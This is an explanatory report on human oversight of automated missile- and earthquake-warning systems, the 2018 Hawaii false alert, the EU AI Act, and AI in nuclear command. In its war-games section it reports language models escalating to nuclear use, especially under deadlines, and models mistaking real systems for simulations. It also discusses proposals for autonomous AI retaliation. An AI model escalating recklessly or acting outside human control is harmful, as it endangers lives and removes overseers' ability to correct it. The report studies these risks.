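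A screen or report should show raw readings and sources beside the conclusion. The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship had a conclusion but did not know where it came from, and the captain of the Vincennes was watching a large screen that did not show altitudes. More detail takes longer to read and may expose secret sources to more people, so designers should choose the few readings that would look different if the conclusion were false. On the Vincennes, a graph of the aircraft's altitude over the previous three minutes would have shown a steady climb.

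When there is time, at least one person should record a judgement before seeing the machine's answer. The evidence for this is indirect, but the students in Skitka's study were much better at noticing events when they had no aid. Recording a judgement first slows the response, and people who have committed to an answer may cling to it when the machine is right. An analyst assessing a ship's cargo could work this way, unlike a Patriot crew with one minute.

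The system should also be able to rate a signal "unknown". Oko's computer gave sunlit clouds its highest rating. An "unknown" would have sent the officers straight to other evidence. But each "unknown" takes up someone's attention, and if they are frequent, officers may start to treat them as "nothing there".

The first response should be reversible where possible. When crews started their bombers' engines in June 1980, officers still had time to find the error, whereas the Patriot crew's first response was to fire a missile. But frequent precautions tire crews and wear out equipment, and an adversary may misread them.

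An irreversible action should not go ahead when a link is broken or an answer is missing. Iran's rules followed this principle, but its equipment did not enforce it, so the Tor operator could fire without an answer from the coordination centre. A lock that needed a code from the centre would have stopped him, but it would also let an enemy disarm the battery by jamming its radio. Designers could make an exception for self-defence, but the Patriot crew fired at the Tornado under a self-defence rule.

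Crews should also rehearse with planted false alarms, where the right response is to refuse approval. These exercises correct for training that rewards only fast reactions, and they reveal whether approval is a formality. If an officer refuses all 30 planted false alarms, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 per cent confidence that he or she approves fewer than about 10 per cent of alarms like them. The exercises must include convincing true alarms, or an officer could pass by refusing everything. Officers may come to assume that any alarm is an exercise. They can also mistake an exercise for an attack, as an officer did in Hawaii.

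### The Hawaii missile alert

Just after 8 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". There was no missile, and no sensor or computer had reported one. An officer at the state's emergency management agency had mistaken a drill for an attack and sent the alert by himself.

The agency had been preparing for a North Korean attack since April 2017. It had run the drill 26 times before, according to *Hawaii Fires Man Who Sent Out False Missile Alert; Top Administrator Resigns* (Civil Beat, 2018). The most detailed account comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters and phone networks. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) describes how each drill began with a call from someone pretending to be US Pacific Command and ended with a test alert that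 was supposed to go no further than the federal gateway for public warnings. The agency regularly gave its officers no notice, to make the drill more realistic.

That morning, the night supervisor decided to run the drill during the shift change because it would be a difficult time to respond. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the departing shift and was not in the room. At 8:05 the night supervisor played a recording over the phone to three day-shift officers. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise". The others understood that it was a drill.

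The employee who sent Hawaii's false missile alert chose it from a menu that mixed live and test messages. The software then showed the same confirmation prompt it used for tests, without repeating the alert's text. He clicked "yes" at 8:07, and after that nobody had a chance to stop it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026), the federal gateway checks whether a message comes from an authorised sender and has the right format, but not whether it is true. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told the Senate on the FCC's behalf that broadcasters and phone companies have no discretion to question an alert.

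Accounts of the recording differ. Wiley says it departed from the agency's script. *False Missile Alert Investigation Released, Miyagi Resigns* (Yoshioka, 2018) reports that Bruce Oliveira, the retired general who led the state's investigation, said officers had practised with this wording 26 times. If Oliveira is right, the agency had been giving its officers contradictory messages for months. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *‘Button pusher’ feels ‘pretty guilty, devastated’ over false missile alert* reports that the officer himself said someone had picked up a phone receiver and cut off part of the message.

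The officer who sent the false missile alert refused to speak to the FCC, so it could not rule out that he knew it was a drill and chose the wrong message by accident. A red screen showing the full text of the alert might have caught that slip, but it would not have stopped an officer who believed a missile was coming, because he would have agreed with the text. A second officer's approval would probably have caught either error. McGinnis says it would have prevented the alert, since only one officer thought the threat was real.

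### Thirty-eight minutes to correct it

The officers learned of the mistake at 8:08, when the sender's phone sounded the alert. Two minutes later, the agency's director told Pacific Command, which already knew, that there had been no launch. At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmission but did not remove the warning from phones that had already received it or send an all-clear.

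The agency posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20. The governor did not know his Twitter password, so he could not repeat the correction until four minutes later. By then, calls from the public had jammed the agency's phone lines. Its website had also crashed after more than 40,000 visits in three minutes, according to Hara's (2018) review for the governor, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*.

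Staff did not meet until 8:27 to discuss sending a correction through the alert system itself. They called FEMA, the federal emergency agency, for advice and got through at 8:30. The DHS inspector general's 2018 report on FEMA, *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)*, found that staff knew they did not need permission but wanted help choosing the type of message. The call settled this in 45 seconds. An official then had to write the correction from scratch, and it went out at 8:45.

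Telling people to take shelter can be reversed, which normally justifies a low threshold for acting. But the agency had never planned how to withdraw an alert, so people who had not heard the correction by other means kept expecting a missile for 38 minutes.

### What would have helped, and what changed

Hara recommended a separate computer for drills. This would have prevented a slip, but an officer who believed the attack was real would have gone to the live terminal instead. Stopping him would also have required the supervisor to lock that terminal during the drill, or the software to require a second person's approval. Some shifts, but not all, already required two people to send a missile alert.

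Calling Pacific Command back would have been an even better check, because its staff could see whether anyone had launched a missile. If a real alert gives people 12 minutes to find shelter, a ten-second question to a colleague uses just over 1 per cent of that time and a one-minute call about 8 per cent.

The drills may have made matters worse. Each was supposed to end with the officer sending a test alert, so refusing was never the correct response. It is unclear how many drills this officer had taken part in. Two other principles are to record a judgement before seeing the machine's output and to let the system return "unknown". Neither would have helped here, because no machine had assessed anything.

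The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) suspended the drills, required two people for every missile test and alert, and added a command that could cancel an alert within seconds. It also prepared a correction message and began requiring advance notice to supervisors. Five weeks after the alert, Hara rated the software change to enforce the two-person rule as half finished, and work on the separate computer had not started. By then the agency had set up a secure line to Pacific Command.

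The inspector general found that FEMA did not require local agencies' software to let users preview or cancel an alert. Officials in Monterey Park, California, had sent a live message when they meant to send a test, and their software could not cancel it. FEMA agreed to require these functions.

In December 2019 Congress passed a law, found in the U.S. Code's *Integrated public alert and warning system* (2020), that gives the federal government the main authority to warn the public of a missile. Congress also directed FEMA to set minimum requirements for local agencies, covering whether one person may send an alert and how to test software without sending a real alert. FEMA must report any false alert to Congress within 15 days.

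Brian Schatz, the Hawaii senator who wrote the measure on missile warnings, argued in Fortune (2019) that fewer steps mean fewer chances for mistakes. This is true of steps that only pass a message along. Hawaii's officers had no sensors of their own, so they could repeat Pacific Command's warning or garble it, but they couldn't check it against other data. Requiring a second person's approval also adds a step, but that person may catch the first one's mistake.

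### Earthquake alerts

Earthquake alerts leave no time for a person to approve them. In the example near the start, the computer's alert goes out after 7 seconds, too late for places within about 25 km. If a seismologist took another 15 seconds to approve it, the zone without warning would extend to 77 km and cover about ten times the area, including the places where the shaking is worst.

People therefore have to decide beforehand what an alert will set off. Slowing a train or telling people to get under a table does little harm if the alert is false. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear power station costs far more, so operators have good reason not to let the same alert trigger one. People can also correct a false alert quickly if they have written the correction in advance. An approval step could have stopped the false Nevada alert of 2025, but it would also have delayed every real alert.

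### Critics of human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's individual decisions. For example, a judge may decide whether to follow a program's advice on releasing a defendant before trial. Green argues that most research shows people cannot do this reliably, and that requiring it therefore does harm. The requirement makes faulty algorithms look safe enough to use and lets agencies and vendors pass the blame to the person who approved the decision.

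Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead of banning algorithms or letting them run alone. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that the planned human checks work. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

The missile-warning record is more encouraging than Green's examples from places such as courts, police forces and welfare offices. But the officers who rejected the false attacks of 1979 and 1980 had separate sensor data and colleagues at other posts, and they could soon see that no missiles had landed. A judge has no similar way to check a prediction of what a defendant will do next month. Green's criticism is therefore strongest against rules that require a person but omit the conditions that person needs. The remedy would be hard to apply to secret military software, which the public cannot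 review, though auditors with security clearances could do part of the work, starting with a request for the results of tests with planted false alarms.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about who takes the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. The blog Memex applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber self-driving car.

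Hawaii fits this description only in part. The agency fired the officer and disciplined neither shift supervisor. Toby Clairmont, a senior official who resigned, told Civil Beat that the agency was about 25 per cent short of staff and had not trained people properly on the new system. He thought the agency had largely set the officer up to fail. The officer agreed, calling the alert "a system failure" in an interview reported in HuffPost's *Hawaii Worker Who Sent Missile Alert*.

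The officer who sent Hawaii's false alert had more control than a typical operator in a moral crumple zone, since he chose the live alert himself while his colleagues recognised the drill. The state's investigators found that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before and had been a "source of concern" for more than ten years. That record also counts against the managers who left him at a terminal from which one person could alarm the whole state. He did not take all the blame. The agency's head resigned, and the state's investigators criticised "insufficient management controls" and "poor computer software design", according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. Firing the officer was defensible, but without the other changes his replacement would have had the same menu and prompt.

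### What Article 14 requires

Several countries, including Argentina and South Africa, require human involvement in some automated decisions. The European Union's AI Act is more specific, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including some used in policing and critical infrastructure.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

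These rules cover competence and the authority to refuse. They do not cover time, information from outside the system, or protection for someone who refuses, unless "support" includes them. The rule closest to an independent check applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. Both people may still make the same mistake if they look at the same blurred photograph.

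The AI Act's requirement on automation bias may achieve little. In Skitka's experiment, teaching students about the bias reduced one kind of error and left the other unchanged. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts the duty mainly on developers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Regulators will also struggle to judge whether oversight is "effective" using traditional compliance tests. They could measure it directly by asking for the rates at which overseers approve correct outputs and deliberately planted incorrect ones.

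Article 14 does not yet apply to any high-risk system. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published nine days earlier postponed it. It will now apply to stand-alone systems in areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery will follow in 2028. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it will not cover an air-defence battery or a missile-warning satellite.

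## How far to automate nuclear warning and response

No treaty limits how much of its nuclear warning system a country may automate. Most disagreement is about the steps before a launch decision, such as judging whether a signal is a missile and telling leaders what it means. Some writers want a machine that would retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders.

### AI in warning systems today

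Whether nuclear warning systems already use AI depends partly on what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop of 30 specialists, reports that the United States uses programs with hand-written rules to combine early-warning data from several command centres. It adds that the military was probably exploring machine learning, in which a program learns from examples, but that much of the equipment was too old to run modern AI.

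Three months later, Shanahan (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, was probably not counting rule-based programs as AI, so the two accounts may agree on the facts. He thinks AI is likely to enter these systems within ten years.

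In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still says the software could help operators if it succeeds.

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, invited companies to build a program that would combine radar data, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the program would have to turn new data into an on-screen result within five seconds. It would give each alert a confidence score, then send it to an analyst in the loop, a person on the loop or an automated process.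 ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) describes the project as a prototype that could lead to a production contract.

The plan covers space and missile threats in general, but its results could easily reach nuclear commanders, since the same American satellites have provided warning of both nuclear attacks and shorter-range missiles. Merging the data in one program could also leave officers without independent confirmation.

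Much less is public about Russia and China. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais) quotes researchers who know of no public information that China has put AI into its military, and who consider Russia's AI even less sophisticated. This is weak evidence about nuclear warning, which both countries keep secret. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) explains that "nuclear command, control and communications" in China refers mainly to the software of command systems, while the American definition also includes the equipment that monitors for attacks. The Chinese and American governments could therefore both promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and mean different things.

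### Using AI to filter and check warnings

Agahi suggests that AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or look for patterns in sensor data that point to broken equipment. Checking for such patterns might have helped in June 1980, when a faulty chip produced missile counts that made no sense as an attack. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, expects AI to bring large benefits to early warning. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he calls the idea of keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether "profoundly wrong".

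The main objection is that a filter can discard an alarm about a real attack. In the earlier example, a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises one false alarm a year, in a country that suffers one attack a century. Suppose a filter removes nine in ten false alarms but also 2 per cent of true ones. An alarm that gets through is then about 9 per cent likely to be real, up from 1 per cent, but the system misses about 3 per cent of attacks, up from 1 per cent.

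Engineers could not verify the 2 per cent figure from experience. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need about 150 real attacks, none of them wrongly rejected as a false alarm, and no nuclear warning system has ever faced a real attack.

A program that leaves every alarm on the screen and adds a comment is safer than one that removes alarms. It might report that three sensors share a failed link, and an officer could check this. If the program also scores how likely each alarm is to be real, officers may still come to treat a low score as permission to ignore the alarm. Detecting broken equipment is the most promising use for such a program, because equipment breaks often enough for engineers to measure how well the program finds faults.

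Faster analysis by AI could give leaders more time to decide, but some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought it might encourage them to decide faster.

### Keeping AI out of warning

The first argument for a ban is that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a system on or to show that it works. Officers may also be unable to tell how the system produced its answer. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in internet governance, who warns that this lack of transparency could make people doubt the system in an emergency.

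Governments can also gain time without AI. The Federation recommends comparing any proposed use of AI with simpler technology or a change of doctrine. A president who has ruled out launch on warning can wait for hours, which is far more time than faster software could save.

A ban on AI would be hard to define because warning systems already use rule-based programs. It also would not keep AI from influencing a nuclear decision. Shanahan points out that AI in ordinary intelligence work, sensors and planning tools can shape what leaders believe without their knowing it. The false report about the Chinese ship reached commanders this way, as a standard intelligence report.

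Such a report could change how officers interpret a warning from equipment that contains no AI. In the earlier example, a crisis raised the chance that an alarm was real from about 1 per cent to 50 per cent. If an AI-written assessment wrongly convinced officers that they were in such a crisis, they would put the chance at 50 per cent when it was still about 1 per cent.

Shanahan therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort and would be useful whether or not a government banned AI from the warning system itself.

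### War games between language models

Some of the evidence against using language models as nuclear advisers comes from simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. Each turn, a player announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

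At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it had a deadline.

News reports describe the main result less precisely, which matters because using a nuclear weapon is much more serious than threatening to use one. Desmarais writes that the models almost always chose to threaten nuclear use, and Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports "nuclear blackmail or escalation" in 95 per cent of scenarios.

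The figure also depends heavily on the scenario. The political scientist Nathan Orlando cites an earlier experiment with language models in an article summarised by RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster. Most of those models escalated even when the game began without a conflict, but they rarely chose nuclear weapons. Payne's games began in a crisis between nuclear powers, so more nuclear use was to be expected.

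Games like these can show that a model is capable of choosing a nuclear strike and what makes that choice more common. The effect of deadlines is especially relevant to missile warning. The games cannot show how likely a model would be to recommend a strike in a real crisis, where the information, instructions and available options would all be different. Payne's games also had no human players, so they do not show whether people would have been more cautious in the same scenarios. Adding human players might not settle that question, because people in a game know that nobody will die.

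An AI model may fail to distinguish a game from a real situation. In the cybersecurity exercises described earlier, models treated the real internet as a simulation. A model that made the same mistake about a nuclear crisis might recommend moves that it would otherwise reject.

Nobody in these games had to persuade a president. A more useful experiment would give experienced officers advice from a model in some simulated crises and from a person in others, then compare the officers' decisions.

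### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

The Soviet Union came close to automating retaliation with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and that Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". Its purpose was to make sure that Soviet missiles could still be launched if an attack destroyed the leadership. According to the usual account, it worked as follows:

1. The leadership activated the system in a crisis.
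2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If they gave the order, special rockets took off and broadcast launch commands to the surviving missiles.

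The fourth step is the most disputed. Some accounts describe a machine that could launch without anyone's approval. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, said that the officers in the bunker remained part of the process. This fits Podvig's account of the preliminary command, which left the launch order to a reserve command post. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but its current design is secret.

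Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely in one respect, because leaders who trust that their forces will retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on warning. A false alarm from a satellite alone could not have set off the whole sequence, because the system also required signs of explosions.

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a counterpart to Perimeter. They argued that faster and stealthier weapons could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order, so the United States might need an AI system that detected an attack and directed American forces according to decisions made in advance. They did not limit its use to cases in which the president was dead. It could also respond before any warhead had landed, so it would be more exposed to false alarms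 than Perimeter.

Orlando opposes automatic retaliation but gives the best argument for it. The argument is that the counterattack would still happen if any part of the command system stopped working, so an enemy could gain nothing by killing the leaders. He estimates that some new weapons could cut the time for a decision to three minutes.

Automation might also make threats more believable, because an enemy could not hope that a leader would lose their nerve. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. In survey experiments reported in their earlier paper, *Out of the Loop* (2025), British members of Parliament and the public found automated nuclear threats more credible. A survey cannot show how a government would respond to such a threat, but the result is plausible.

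Perimeter could deter an enemy only if the enemy knew about it, but the Soviet Union kept it secret. Its main effect in those years can only have been on Soviet leaders.

The strongest objection to a fully automatic system is that it could retaliate against the wrong country even if all its conditions for launch were met. If terrorists set off a nuclear bomb in the capital, the sensors would detect a real nuclear explosion and the links to the leadership could be cut, but the sensors would not show who had planted the bomb. Officers in a bunker might wait for more information, whereas a fully automatic system would have to launch at someone or do nothing, according to a rule written years before.

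The United States also has less need for such a machine than Lowther and McGiffin suggest. It has missile submarines that an attacker cannot expect to find, airborne command posts and a legal line of presidential succession. Strengthening these would make retaliation more certain without removing the last chance to discover a mistake. A country with few survivable weapons would gain more from automation, but the harm from an error would be just as great.

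### What governments have promised

The United States' 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its main statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a person in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar joint promise that year.

Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower, non-binding statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, but that getting the same sentence into both countries' accounts of the meeting was a success.

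The word "informing" makes a large difference. Suppose a program merges the sensor data, discards a radar reading that does not fit, and shows the president a 97 per cent probability of attack. If the president then orders a launch, a human has made the decision, as the 2024 statement requires. But the program has interpreted the evidence, and the president may never learn about the discarded reading.

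The 2022 promise appears to require a person at that earlier stage too. But it does not define which actions are "critical" or how closely the person must check them. An officer who approved the program's assessment without seeing the radar reading might satisfy the wording. Su and colleagues find the same problem internationally, because governments have not specified which steps people must control, and may mean either a human in the loop or on the loop.

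American law leaves similar room for automation. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires "positive human actions". This statement of policy concerns executing a decision and sets no rules for interpreting a warning. A 2023 bill to bar funding for launches without meaningful human control did not pass. The 2022 review is also only policy, which a later administration can replace. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI would remain subordinate to human authority but that his command would use it to speed up decisions.

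President Trump discussed the military use of AI with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (Anews, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Bessent's statement applies to more than nuclear weapons, but it does not define "major" or cover the analysis that leads to an action. According to *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026), China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin also issued a declaration repeating that nobody can win a nuclear war.

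In December 2025 the UN General Assembly asked for more than these leaders have promised: "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Pravda.Ru reports that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, and that these states objected that the resolution's vague language could restrict their military development.

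The resolution is not binding. Its opponents do not necessarily want machines to launch missiles, and three of them had made the 2022 promise. But their votes show that they would not accept the Assembly's broader wording, which covers whole systems as well as decisions.

The United States has also become less willing to support UN resolutions on military AI in general. Only Russia and North Korea voted against one in committee in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025, the United States joined them in voting against a similar resolution in the full Assembly.

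India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (*India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, News India Times, 2026). In early December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control and warned specifically about AI in early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

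The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does include the five main nuclear powers, has produced nothing on the subject. Its review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that an important obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The conference did not deal with AI, though AI was not the reason it failed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

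### Independent fail-safe reviews

A government could allow AI in nuclear warning but require outsiders to examine each use. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every nuclear-armed country to conduct fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic studies of how to keep nuclear and related systems safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

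The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have no time to question them. It also warns that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier safety reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. A review would need both advanced AI developers and nuclear operators, because the developers generally do not understand nuclear operations and many operators do not understand advanced AI.

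A country can review its own systems this way without waiting for a treaty or showing them to an enemy. Reviewers can also approve a program that looks for broken sensors while rejecting one that estimates an enemy's intentions. They could follow a single alert from the sensor to the president and list every program that changed it. They could also switch off the AI during an exercise to see whether officers can still assess a warning.

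The United States would have to create standards for this work. The Federation found no agreed American guidance for judging a proposed use of AI in nuclear command, or for comparing it with alternatives.

The main objection is that a review could make an untestable system look safe. Reviewers can test how a program handles equipment faults and planted false alarms, but like its designers, they have no real nuclear attacks to test it on. Green's criticism of human oversight also applies, because official approval can encourage people to use a system that does not deserve their trust. Secrecy makes this worse because the government would choose who could see the evidence and how much of the reviewers' report to publish.

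Software also changes quickly. If reviewers visited every five years and engineers replaced a program every six months, nine out of ten versions would enter service without a review. Each new version would therefore need to pass the same tests before entering service, and officers would need a way to return to the old version if the new one failed.
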